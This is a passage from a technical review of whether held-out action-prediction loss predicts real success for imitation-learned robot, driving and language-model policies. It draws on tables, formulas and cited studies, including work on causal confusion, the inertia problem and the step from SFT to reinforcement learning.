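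They measured agreement partly with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and partly with the *mean maximum rank violation*. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$ and $N$ is the number of policies, this is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbb{1}\big[\text{the score orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}\big] .$$

Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 75% and 10% of the time. A score that swaps the first two has a violation of 0.03, and one that swaps the last two has a violation of 0.43. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although only the second mistake matters much in practice.

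| Average over three tasks | Correlation with real success (1 is best) | Mean maximum rank violation (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Validation error | 0.31 | 0.375 |
| SIMPLER, matched to the real scene | 0.92 | 0.056 |

The simulation predicted real success much better than validation error did. With only six checkpoints, though, validation error's correlation of 0.31 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.7 to 0.9, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well validation error usually works. The rank violation is more informative because it shows that validation error often misordered policies whose real success rates were far apart.

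*AutoEval* repeated the comparison with 50 human-run rollouts on each of five tasks, using a different arm. It lists validation errors for five policies.

| Policy | Mean squared error on 400 validation trajectories | Successes in 250 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| SuSIE-LL | 0.009 | 0 |
| OpenVLA | 0.015 | 99 |
| SuSIE | 0.018 | 25 |
| Octo | 0.023 | 2 |
| Open $\pi_0$ | 0.085 | 126 |

The policy with the lowest error never succeeded, and the one with the highest error succeeded most often. The rank correlation between error and success is +0.60 for raw errors and +0.40 for errors on normalised actions. Much of this correlation depends on the first row, which the error table labels "GCBC", for goal-conditioned behaviour cloning, and which is apparently the same policy as SuSIE-LL. Without that row, the correlations fall to +0.2 and −0.2. SuSIE-LL steers towards an image of the goal, and if the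 scoring took that image from the recording, the held-out actions would have been easier to predict. These results are a good reason not to rank unrelated policies by validation error, but they don't show that higher error makes a policy better.

### Arms that never start

SmolVLA failed so many rollouts because its arm often stayed in its rest position for the full 30 seconds. This happened in 94 of its 200 rollouts and in 106 of 110 for untrimmed Diffusion Policy, but never with ACT or $\pi_{0.5}$. Cowling checked the recorded commands and found that they also stayed close to the rest position, so motor failure was not the cause.

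Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure because the operator always moved eventually. In a typical demonstration, the arm is still for the first 2.8 seconds, or about 84 frames. For the first 60 frames, the next 24 recorded actions all keep the arm still. Of the motionless frames, only the last 24, about 5% of a demonstration, have any movement among the actions that Diffusion Policy would execute. A policy that freezes therefore loses little accuracy on those frames. The recording then shows the arm already reaching for the ball, whereas in a rollout the arm would still be at rest. Driving researchers call a similar failure the inertia problem.

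The idle frames don't make freezing inevitable, however. If Diffusion Policy reproduced the operator's mix of actions at rest, about 29% of its chunks would include some movement. It executes about 37 chunks in 30 seconds, so it would almost certainly start moving in that time. A policy that replays the nearest training example could stay frozen, because an unchanging image would lead it to the same motionless chunk each time. This explanation would fit the memorisation that He and colleagues observed in Diffusion Policy, but Cowling did not test it.

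Cowling tested the effect of the idle frames by removing them from the start of every demonstration and retraining Diffusion Policy. This cut 17.4% of all frames. In four matched pairs of training runs, success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70. To check whether the arm or the room had changed in the meantime, Cowling retrained one policy on the untrimmed data and ran it alongside those trained on trimmed data. The retrained policy failed to start in 9 of 10 rollouts.

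Despite this improvement, the trimmed policies scored slightly worse on their own held-out data, although the comparison isn't exact because trimming also removed easy frames from that data.

Idle frames only partly explain why the arm failed to start. With the same untrimmed Diffusion Policy checkpoints, it started in 2 of 50 rollouts in dim light and 16 of 50 in brighter light, which was closer to that of the demonstrations. SmolVLA improved only from 32 to 36 of 50. Cowling also repeated two of the untrimmed Diffusion Policy training runs with parameter averaging, and the arm then started in 12 of 20 rollouts, compared with 2 of 20 without averaging. The averaging may not have caused the difference, since these were separate training runs, but the held-out scores were again nearly identical.

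ACT never froze, possibly because it predicts long chunks. Each chunk has 100 steps and covers 3.3 seconds, so most of the training targets from the rest position include the start of the movement. But $\pi_{0.5}$, which was trained on the same untrimmed demonstrations, never froze either, and it predicts only 50 steps.

The held-out score predicted SmolVLA's success much better once the arm had moved. Cowling found that action error had a correlation of −0.81 with success among rollouts that started, compared with −0.18 with how often the arm started. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of the rollouts that started and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 73%, which matches their nearly equal errors.

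The −0.81 correlation still needs the correction that Cowling applied to the overall correlations. SmolVLA's success rate among started rollouts rose from 11% with 12 demonstrations to 71% with 200, while its action error fell, so the amount of data could again explain most of the correlation. Some of the success rates also come from only two or three started rollouts. The result suggests that failure to start hides a real link between prediction and skill, but it doesn't show that one could use action error to pick the best of several SmolVLA policies trained on the same demonstrations.

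Cowling proposes an offline test for policies that fail to start moving. The test would show each policy the opening frames of the held-out demonstrations and check whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet compared the results of such a test with the rollouts. Until someone does, Cowling recommends reporting separately how often a policy starts and how often it succeeds after starting.

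### Loss and action error during training

The comparisons so far use only the final checkpoint of each run. Cowling also scored the 700 checkpoints saved while ACT, Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA were training. The table shows the change from the first checkpoint, saved a tenth of the way through training, to the last.

| Policy | Held-out loss, 12 demonstrations | Held-out loss, 200 demonstrations | Action error, 12 demonstrations | Action error, 200 demonstrations |
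|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | ×1.0 | ×1.0 | −4% | −2% |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | ×3.5 | ×4.7 | −2% | −29% |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | ×2.8 | ×5.3 | +3% | −18% |
| SmolVLA | ×2.8 | ×2.0 | +2% | −12% |

For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, held-out loss was lowest at the first checkpoint at every dataset size, then rose two- to fivefold. Meanwhile, action error stayed about the same when there were few demonstrations and fell when there were many. This pattern is expected from denoising and flow-matching networks that memorise their training actions. Early stopping on held-out loss would have ended all of these runs at the first checkpoint, where action error was up to 41% higher than at the end. ACT's loss is an action error, so its loss and action-error curves match.

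Cowling concludes that action error is a sound way to decide when to stop training. ACT came within 2% of its final error after 20,000 to 40,000 of its 100,000 updates. Diffusion Policy with 100 or 200 untrimmed demonstrations was still improving at the end, and its error fell by about 5% over the second half of training. Tracking action error can therefore save computing time or show that a run was too short. It would have made little difference to which checkpoint Cowling tested, because the final checkpoint's average error was never more than 5.3% above the lowest in training.

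But Cowling ran only final checkpoints on the arm, so the evidence for this advice comes from predicted actions. Success could keep changing after action error levels off. Cowling cites an earlier simulated experiment in which ACT's success rose by more than 15% while its validation loss changed by only 2%. Block and colleagues found large swings between neighbouring checkpoints, which is another reason for caution.

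Cowling also recommends held-out scores for finding broken runs, such as one that trained on the wrong list of demonstrations. The arm experiments produced policies that could have tested this. Cowling first fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original network and trains small added matrices, here 0.07% of the model's weights. These policies succeeded in 4 of 110 rollouts, compared with 130 of 200 when Cowling trained all the weights in the part of the network that produces actions. The validation study leaves the low-rank policies out of its comparison, so it doesn't show whether their action error would have revealed the failure.

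These results come from one task, one arm and one operator. The number of updates was also fixed, so ACT trained on each frame about 130 times with 12 demonstrations but only 8 times with 200. The study therefore can't separate the effect of having more demonstrations from the effect of repeating each one less often.

### Scaling curves for large robot models

Developers of large robot models increasingly use held-out action error to measure the benefit of more data. Their datasets contain thousands of hours of robot recordings or of people working with their hands, filmed from head-mounted cameras. In *Motus2* (2026), the lowest held-out error for predicting human hand movements follows

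$$L \approx 0.101 - 0.005\ln D ,$$

where $D$ is the number of hours. It falls from about 0.063 at 2,000 hours to 0.051 at 20,000. *IronMind* (2026) reports a similar straight line against the logarithm of the data, from 250 to 10,000 hours. *HumanScale* (2026) measures the loss after further training on robot data and finds that it falls steadily as the human recordings used for pretraining grow from 100 to 5,000 hours. *Mind to Hand* (2025) fits a curve that predicts validation loss from the number of times training repeats the same robot data.

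These curves show that more data improves prediction. *Motus2* also reports real-robot success rates, but for other comparisons, so it doesn't show whether lower prediction error goes with higher success. *IronMind* also reports a blind vote on motions predicted for held-out frames. Raters preferred the model trained on 10,000 hours of data to the one trained on 250 hours in 47 of the 70 votes that weren't ties, but they were still judging open-loop behaviour.

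Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct check in *EgoScale*. They pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human recordings and measured each model's error on 2,000 held-out human episodes. They then trained each model further on robot demonstrations of five tasks, such as sorting cards and transferring liquid with a syringe, and ran it on a real robot with two dexterous hands. As the pretraining data increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, held-out error fell and the average task-completion score, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.30 to 0.71.

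The fit between error and amount of data is very close, with an $R^2$ of 0.998. The printed formula, $L = 0.024 - 0.003\ln D$ with $D$ in hours, can't be right, because it gives a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours. If $D$ is in thousands of hours, the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015, which is more plausible.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the error strongly predicts performance on the robot. But their five models differ in the amount of data, the same confounder as in the ball-picking study. The number of hours, or anything that changes steadily with it, would order the five models equally well. The finding is still useful because it shows that learning to predict human hands carries over to a robot. It doesn't show that researchers could use the error to choose between two models pretrained on the same 20,000 hours.

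The same limitation applies to *UniWAM* (2026) and to *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025), from the robotics company Generalist AI. In *UniWAM*, validation loss and real-world success both improved as the data grew from 250 to 5,000 hours. In *GEN-0*, held-out error fell on all 16 groups of tasks with more pretraining data, and success rates also rose in blind trials on real robots. Generalist AI gives no correlation between held-out error and success rate.

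Held-out action error can also show ordinary overfitting at this scale. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), models trained on an eighth or a quarter of about 20,000 hours of data improved and then got worse at predicting held-out actions, while training on larger shares gave lower errors. So flow-matching policies do not always have the steady or falling action error seen in Cowling's runs.

A stronger test would compare models trained on equal amounts of different data. Generalist AI comes close to this by comparing models pretrained on eight datasets from several suppliers, and it uses the comparison to decide what data to collect next. On dexterous tasks, the highest held-out error among the eight models is less than 5% above the lowest, and the company reports no success rates for these models.

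## Driving: low prediction error and poor driving

Years before Cowling's arm froze in its rest position, driving researchers knew of policies that predict well but never start moving. They traced such failures to shortcuts, patterns in the recordings that predict the driver's actions without causing them. A shortcut works as well on held-out recordings as on the training data because the same driver produced both. Training loss and held-out loss therefore fall together with little gap between them, and the textbook diagram shows no overfitting, even though the shortcut fails once the policy takes over the controls.

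### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical networks that learn to drive from images taken inside a car. The first network's images include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes, and the second gets the same images with the dashboard masked. In the recordings, the first network can predict braking from the light alone. On the road, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian in front of the car. The second network has to learn to detect the pedestrian, and it drives well.

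*Causal confusion* is the mistake of treating something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause. One symptom is that a policy drives worse when given more information. To produce the effect deliberately, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in several simple tasks. In Pong, they printed it on the screen as a small number. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out data. The Pong policy that could see the number had a lower held-out loss than the one that couldn't, but played worse.

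They also cite another group's driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions had better held-out perplexity than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

### Copying the last action

Past positions are harmful because they reveal what the driver was just doing, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes at every step until the light turns green and then accelerates at every step. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only once, at the step when the car should start.

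Suppose an expert driver has two actions, braking and accelerating, and repeats the previous action on 95% of steps. One policy always predicts the expert's previous action. Another uses only the current view of the road and is right on 93% of steps, both when the expert repeats an action and when the expert changes it.

| | Copies the last action | Watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training data | 95% | 93% |
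| Accuracy on held-out data | 95% | 93% |
| Accuracy when the expert changes action | 0% | 93% |

The copying policy is 95% accurate on any held-out data from this expert, but it never starts a manoeuvre. When it drives, it copies its own last action, so a car that begins with the brake on keeps braking. The other policy sometimes brakes or accelerates for a single step by mistake, but it sets off when the light changes. Log loss also wrongly ranks the copying policy as better. If each policy's confidence matches its accuracy, the copying policy's loss is 0.20 nats and the other's is 0.25. Sampling actions from the copying policy's probabilities would get the car moving after 20 steps on average, whatever the colour of the light.

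A policy that copied and also used the light could predict better than copying alone, with accuracy close to 100%, and held-out accuracy would correctly rank it first. But once a network has learned to copy, only one step in twenty trains it to use the light.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robots, not in cars. Each policy received the two most recent observations, from which it could work out the last action. The researchers then trained a separate network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. On all six robots, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For Humanoid, the network's squared error was 0.018 for the clone and 0.693 for the expert. The more predictable a clone's actions were relative to the expert's, the less reward it tended to earn. Some HalfCheetah clones never moved from their resting position. The test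 is useful for diagnosing copying, but it needs rollouts because the clone has to produce the actions.

### Cars that stay stopped

A policy can also get stuck when its input contains no history. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained a policy in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on recordings of an automated expert. The policy received one camera image, a navigation command and the car's current speed.

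The resulting failure is called the *inertia problem*. If a car waits at a light for 30 seconds and the camera records ten frames per second, the speed is zero in all 300 frames and the driver accelerates only in the last. The rule "if the speed is zero, stay put" is right 99.7% of the time. More recordings of the same kind of driving don't correct the rule, because it is about as accurate on them too.

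Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and counted the trips that failed because the car stood still for at least the last eight seconds. The share of these failures grew with the amount of training data. In most conditions, the policies trained on ten hours drove best, especially in dense traffic and in an unfamiliar town.

To remedy this, they made the network also predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would learn visual signs of how fast the car should be going. In the unfamiliar town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic it made almost no difference (54% against 56%), and some cars still got stuck.

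### Forty-five driving models

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and two colleagues, 2018) compares six measures of steering error on held-out recordings with the success rate of driving in an unfamiliar town. The team trained 45 models in CARLA, varying the data, network and training method, and tested 11 checkpoints of each model, with 25 trips per test.

Two of the measures were squared and absolute error. Two more weighted the absolute error by the car's speed, one of them also adding up errors over several steps so that a steady drift to one side would count more. The fifth counted how often the model confused steering left, going straight and steering right. The last, *thresholded relative error*, is the share of frames in which

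$$|\hat a - a| \ge \alpha\,|a| ,$$

where $a$ is the recorded steering angle and $\hat a$ the predicted one. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an error of one degree counts when the driver steers by two degrees but not in a turn of twenty.

| Measure of steering error | Validation data | Strength of correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Forward camera | 0.39 |
| Absolute error | Forward camera | 0.61 |
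| Thresholded relative error | Forward camera | 0.64 |
| Left, straight or right | Forward camera | 0.65 |
| Squared error | With noise added to the controls | 0.54 |
| Squared error | Three cameras | 0.77 |

Weighting errors by speed or adding them up over time did not improve on plain absolute error. Better validation data helped most. The two extra cameras point 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble what a car would see after turning off course. Noise in the controls pushes the car off course, so the recordings include the expert's corrections, as in the gripper example.

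Two of the models had similar steering errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed made a large mistake in a turn, which hardly affected its average error.

The researchers also checked whether each measure identified the best driver when only one design choice varied, such as the loss function or the amount of data. Thresholded relative error did so in 10 of 12 comparisons. Squared error did so in 6, barely better than the four to five expected from choosing at random. But some of these comparisons depend on a single trip. In one, the best model succeeded in two of 25 trips, and two of its rivals succeeded in one.

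Each correlation leaves out the half of the models that did worse on that measure, so the correlations do not all describe the same models. The models learned only to steer, while the expert's program controlled the throttle and brake, so a car could not get stuck through inertia. The correlation of 0.77 for steering may therefore be of little use in judging a policy that also controls the throttle and brake.

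### Good scores without a camera

By 2023, many researchers were comparing driving models on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. A model predicts the car's path for the next three seconds, and its main score is the average distance between the predicted path and the one the human driver took. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues trained a small network that received no images, only the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading planner that uses cameras.

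Researchers commonly derive the command from where the car goes in the next three seconds, so it reveals part of the answer. Without the command, the error was still only 0.35 metres. Zhai and colleagues describe their network as an impractical toy and attribute its low error to the benchmark.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the data. They repeated the test without the past positions and also measured how often a predicted path hits the edge of the road.

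| Model | Average error (m) | Paths that hit the road edge |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and the car's own motion | 0.46 | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and the car's own motion | 0.37 | 2.47% |
| Small network, the car's own motion only | 0.35 | 2.93% |
| Straight ahead at the current speed | 0.83 | 8.62% |

Driving straight ahead had a lower error than camera-only UniAD but hit the road edge more than four times as often. The road-edge measure reveals dangerous paths better, but it does not specifically detect the shortcut. Li and colleagues' simple camera-based planner, which also used the car's motion, hit the edge slightly more often than the network without cameras (3.16%).

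Changing the inputs gave direct evidence of the shortcut. When the researchers gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything around the car, but its planning error hardly changed. When they altered its speed reading, the planned path changed drastically. *CausalVAD* (2026) reports the same dependence on speed in a smaller version of VAD, whose error rose sharply without the speed input. These tests show that a model can score well on nuScenes while making little use of its camera images. Neither Zhai's group nor Li's ran its models in closed loop, so it remains unclear from these tests how such a model drives.

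### Scoring the plan

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, also uses real recordings but does not measure the distance from the human's path. It simulates the car following its planned path for four seconds and computes

$$\text{score} = N \times D \times \frac{5T + 2C + 5P}{12} ,$$

where $N$ is for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, $D$ for staying on the road, $T$ for keeping a safe time gap, $C$ for comfort and $P$ for progress. Leaving the road sets the whole score to zero.

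*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for methods tested both on recordings and on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 closed-loop routes in CARLA. For eight methods, the rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the closed-loop driving score was 0.90. For seven methods with a distance error, the paper gives a correlation of −0.36 between that error and the driving score, although the numbers in its table give about −0.14. Neither negative correlation is significantly different from zero.

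The 0.90 correlation partly reflects large differences between older and newer methods. Among the five methods with the highest NAVSIM scores, it is 0.6. One of these, SafeDrive, had the best safety ratings but fell from third place to fifth in closed loop, where cautious driving incurs penalties for slowness. The methods may also have used different networks or training data on the two benchmarks. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts a commercial driver-assistance model, finds that NAVSIM scores only weakly reflect closed-loop ability.

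Even if the strong correlation holds up, it is not evidence that held-out action-prediction loss predicts driving performance, because NAVSIM does not score a plan by how closely it matches the human's. A safe path gets the full score even if no human took it, and a plan close to the human's scores zero if it clips a kerb.

### Agreement at a larger scale

The best evidence that prediction loss indicates driving performance comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of the same design on up to 447,000 hours of human driving. The models received a map and the positions of nearby road users instead of camera images, and predicted how everyone would move. Held-out loss fell along a smooth curve as training compute grew. The researchers then briefly trained the models to follow a route and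 ran them in 30-second simulations, and failures fell along a similar curve.

They suggest that earlier studies found disagreement because they compared models with different designs and training objectives. This can't be the whole explanation, because an NVIDIA study, *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), also varied the data for one simple design and got a different result. The researchers trained camera-based models on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. Prediction error kept improving up to the largest dataset. In simulation, the average distance before the car left the road stopped improving at 256 hours, at about one kilometre, and larger networks did not help.

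The two studies differ in ways that could account for this. NVIDIA's models were trained on real images but tested on simulated ones, in only two motorway scenarios. Naumann and colleagues altered the training images to try to reduce the difference between real and simulated images, but the plateau remained. They think covariate shift is part of the cause.

Waymo's measure of failure also makes prediction loss and driving performance more likely to agree, because two of its three criteria measure imitation. A simulated trip fails if the car causes a collision, or if it makes much more or much less progress than the human driver did. Baniodeh and colleagues also used closed-loop runs to adjust how assertively each model drove, which isn't possible with only held-out recordings. Compute is also a confounder, as the hours of recordings were in *EgoScale*, so the result doesn't show that loss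 can be used to choose between two models trained with equal compute.

Smaller improvements in prediction are a less reliable sign of better driving. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) combined models that predict other road users' movements with several planners. More accurate predictions did not always lead to better driving, and in some cases a model with 86% fewer parameters did as well or better. Such mismatches can have causes besides shortcuts and covariate shift. For example, *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points out that a predicted path can be close to the human's even if the car's controller cannot follow it.

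### Validation data that breaks the shortcut

Defenders of held-out evaluation can attribute these failures to poor validation data. If the recordings included cars that had drifted off course, or an expert's answers in states the policy itself reached, a policy relying on a shortcut would predict the wrong action and its error would rise. The increase from 0.39 to 0.77 in the 2018 study supports this.

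In two other experiments, perturbing the car was not enough. In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues added noise to the expert's controls and used a validation set built as in the 2018 paper to decide when to stop training. Cars still got stuck more often as the training data grew. The Grand Theft Auto experiment also perturbed the expert's driving, but the policy given past positions still drove worse despite having the better validation score.

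A perturbation exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the pattern the policy relies on. Pushing a moving car sideways tests whether the policy can steer back, but not whether it has learned that stopped cars stay stopped. A validation set for this inertia problem needs many moments when a stopped car should start moving. Ordinary recordings contain some of these, so scoring them separately would be an easy first check, as in the last row of the copying example.

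*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added perturbed states to the second version of NAVSIM. The method reconstructs each recorded scene in three dimensions and renders what the car would see from positions up to two metres to either side of the human's path, and further ahead or behind. The planner receives the real images first, then the rendered ones. The views that count most towards its score are those close to where its first plan would have taken the car.

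Cao and colleagues tested the method on 83 planners in a closed-loop simulator. A planner's distance from the human's path had almost no correlation with its closed-loop score. A NAVSIM-style score on the original scenes correlated at 0.83, and adding the perturbed states raised this to 0.89, so most of the improvement came from changing what the score measures. The planners received exact maps and vehicle positions, so the test did not check the rendered images. Cao and colleagues have not compared the scores with real driving.

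A separate test with a camera-based planner shows that the new positions are difficult in themselves. The planner scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on rendered images from the same positions and 44.2 on rendered images from the perturbed ones. The small network without cameras that did well on nuScenes scored only 14.1 on this benchmark, while the other learned planners in the comparison scored between 25.1 and 54.5. Perturbation doesn't fully explain this low score, because the network's plans already left the road in 44% of the original scenes.

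Cao and colleagues say that the method can reveal causal confusion, but it is a weak test of whether a policy copies past motion, because each rendered view comes with a motion history taken from human driving. A policy that copies this history is still copying a competent driver. *LaWanle* (2026) criticises the benchmark more generally because a model never sees a view produced by its own plan.

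An expert who labels the policy's own states, as in DAgger, avoids that limitation. De Haan and colleagues proposed a version that needs far fewer labels. They train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, let it drive, and find the states where the choice of subset changes its action most. The expert labels only those states, and the method keeps the subset that best predicts the expert's labels. In the brake-light example, one such state would have a pedestrian ahead and the light off. The expert brakes, which rules out the policy that brakes only when the light is on. The method worked in their tests, but these were simple tasks to which they had added the misleading input themselves.

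If no expert is available, controlling how each run begins may be enough. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state to find which inputs the policy should ignore, and demonstrate this on two small control problems.

Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is the right diagnosis. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes these failures to covariate shift caused by feedback. It adds that each targeted fix has so far worked only for the failure it was designed for, and that the general remedy, asking an expert while the policy runs, is expensive. According to *RoG-DAgger* (2026), vision-language-action models for driving still learn mainly from fixed recordings. The paper proposes further training on the states a model reaches when it drives.

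## Language models fine-tuned on demonstrations

Developers turn a general language model into an assistant partly by training it on example answers, a step called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). This is behaviour cloning. The model writes one *token* at a time, a word or piece of a word. As *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out, the state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. For a prompt $x$ and a recorded answer $y_1,\dots,y_H$, the loss is

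$$-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\pi_\theta\big(y_h\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{h-1}\big),$$

the log loss of a policy that chooses from a finite list of actions. Researchers usually report held-out loss as an average per token.

The dynamics of text are known exactly, unlike the physics that a robot or car has to handle, because the next state is the old text with the new token added. Rollouts therefore need only computing time. Errors can still compound because the model is trained to continue the writer's text but in use must continue its own, a mismatch that language researchers call *exposure bias*. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), which removed the horizon from the log-loss guarantee, applies that result to language models that receive one reward at the end of each answer.

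### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on contractor-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. They split the data by user, so no user's prompts appeared in both the training and validation sets. Validation loss began to rise after one pass through the data, but they trained for 16 because the extra training improved human preference ratings.

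It also improved the score from a *reward model*, a separate network trained on contractors' rankings of several answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final checkpoint by this score on validation prompts. Unlike held-out loss, the score is computed on answers that the fine-tuned model writes itself, but it only estimates what people like. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the preferences of contractors outside their training group 69.6% of the time.

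Overfitting did hurt the reward model. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairwise comparisons into one dataset, each answer appeared in several comparisons, and the model overfit in a single pass. Keeping all the comparisons for a prompt in one batch greatly improved accuracy on unseen comparisons. Held-out data revealed a real fault in the reward model, as it did for the value function in the chess study.

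### Predicting the result of reinforcement learning

Developers of reasoning models often fine-tune on worked solutions first, then apply reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers. The second stage takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to know in advance which fine-tuned model will perform best after it. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B with different numbers of examples and passes. They then ran reinforcement learning on each resulting model and measured final accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. Each reinforcement learning run took up to five days.

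The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual final accuracy, so here a value near +1 is good. Pass@64 is the share of problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

| Measured after fine-tuning | Llama3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Models with a higher held-out loss gained less from reinforcement learning. For example, Mistral's accuracy after fine-tuning kept rising for up to four passes over the data, but its accuracy after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two fine-tuning passes.

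The way the second stage works suggests a reason. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and training makes the correct ones more likely. A model that always solves 30% of the questions and never solves the rest has three times the accuracy of one that solves every question one time in ten. But the first model's 16 answers to a question are all right or all wrong, which leaves nothing to reinforce, while the second produces at least one correct answer to about 81% of the questions. Repeated fine-tuning may push a model towards the first type. Held-out loss would then rise, because the model gives little probability to any solution other than its most likely one.

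These correlations come from 16 Llama models and 10 Mistral models. The number of examples and passes may confound them, as the number of demonstrations may for Cowling's arm. Kang and colleagues also warn against using the loss to compare models fine-tuned on different datasets, such as short and long solutions, because the loss then also reflects differences between the datasets. Pass@64 still worked in that comparison, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98. For a third model, Qwen3-4B, most fine-tuning variants reached similar accuracy after reinforcement learning, so Kang and colleagues present it only as a qualitative example.

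### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a theoretical account of what a model needs before the second stage. They analyse *Best-of-N*, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If $\pi_D$ is the source of the training answers and $\hat\pi$ the trained model, their *coverage profile* is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

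This is the share of answers that are at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under the source. Despite the name, a low value is good. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed.

Two hypothetical models illustrate how this differs from held-out loss. For every prompt, Model E puts 5% of its probability on good answers, in the same proportions as the source, and the rest on bad ones. Model F matches the source on 95% of prompts, but on the other 5% it gives good answers a total probability of one in a billion.

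| | Excess held-out loss (nats per answer) | Success with 1 attempt | Success with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 3.0 | 5% | 99.4% |
| Model F | 1.0 | 95% | 95% |

F ranks first on held-out loss. It is the best choice for a single attempt but not for a hundred, so no single number could give the correct ranking for both.

The excess loss, which is the KL divergence from the source, does limit how bad coverage can be:

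$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\ln N - 1}.$$

With $N=1{,}000$ and an excess of half a nat, the model misses at most 8.5% of answers. With an excess of 6 nats, the bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative, and the excess for a whole answer generally grows with its length. Chen and colleagues construct a simple family of models in which any learning method that picks a member of the family can, with probability at least a quarter, have an excess of $H/4n$ or more after training on $n$ answers of $H$ tokens. But their main theorem shows that if the source is among the candidate models, the candidate that assigns the training data the highest probability achieves good coverage without this dependence on length, and coverage improves faster for larger $N$.

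Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a graph-reasoning task where they could compute the source's probabilities. KL divergence fell throughout training, while coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage was the better predictor of success. Picking checkpoints through a tournament of pairwise comparisons also gave better ones than picking by lowest KL divergence. The theory mainly concerns pretraining on large text collections, and the researchers extend it to fine-tuning with caveats. Human writers' probabilities are unknown, so a developer would have to use a substitute such as the tournament.

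### Accuracy straight after fine-tuning

Held-out loss is a much poorer guide when no reinforcement learning follows. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues trained three models on long worked solutions in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Every run in the table had 51,200 updates, each on a single example. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on two mathematics competitions and a science test.

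| Passes × examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
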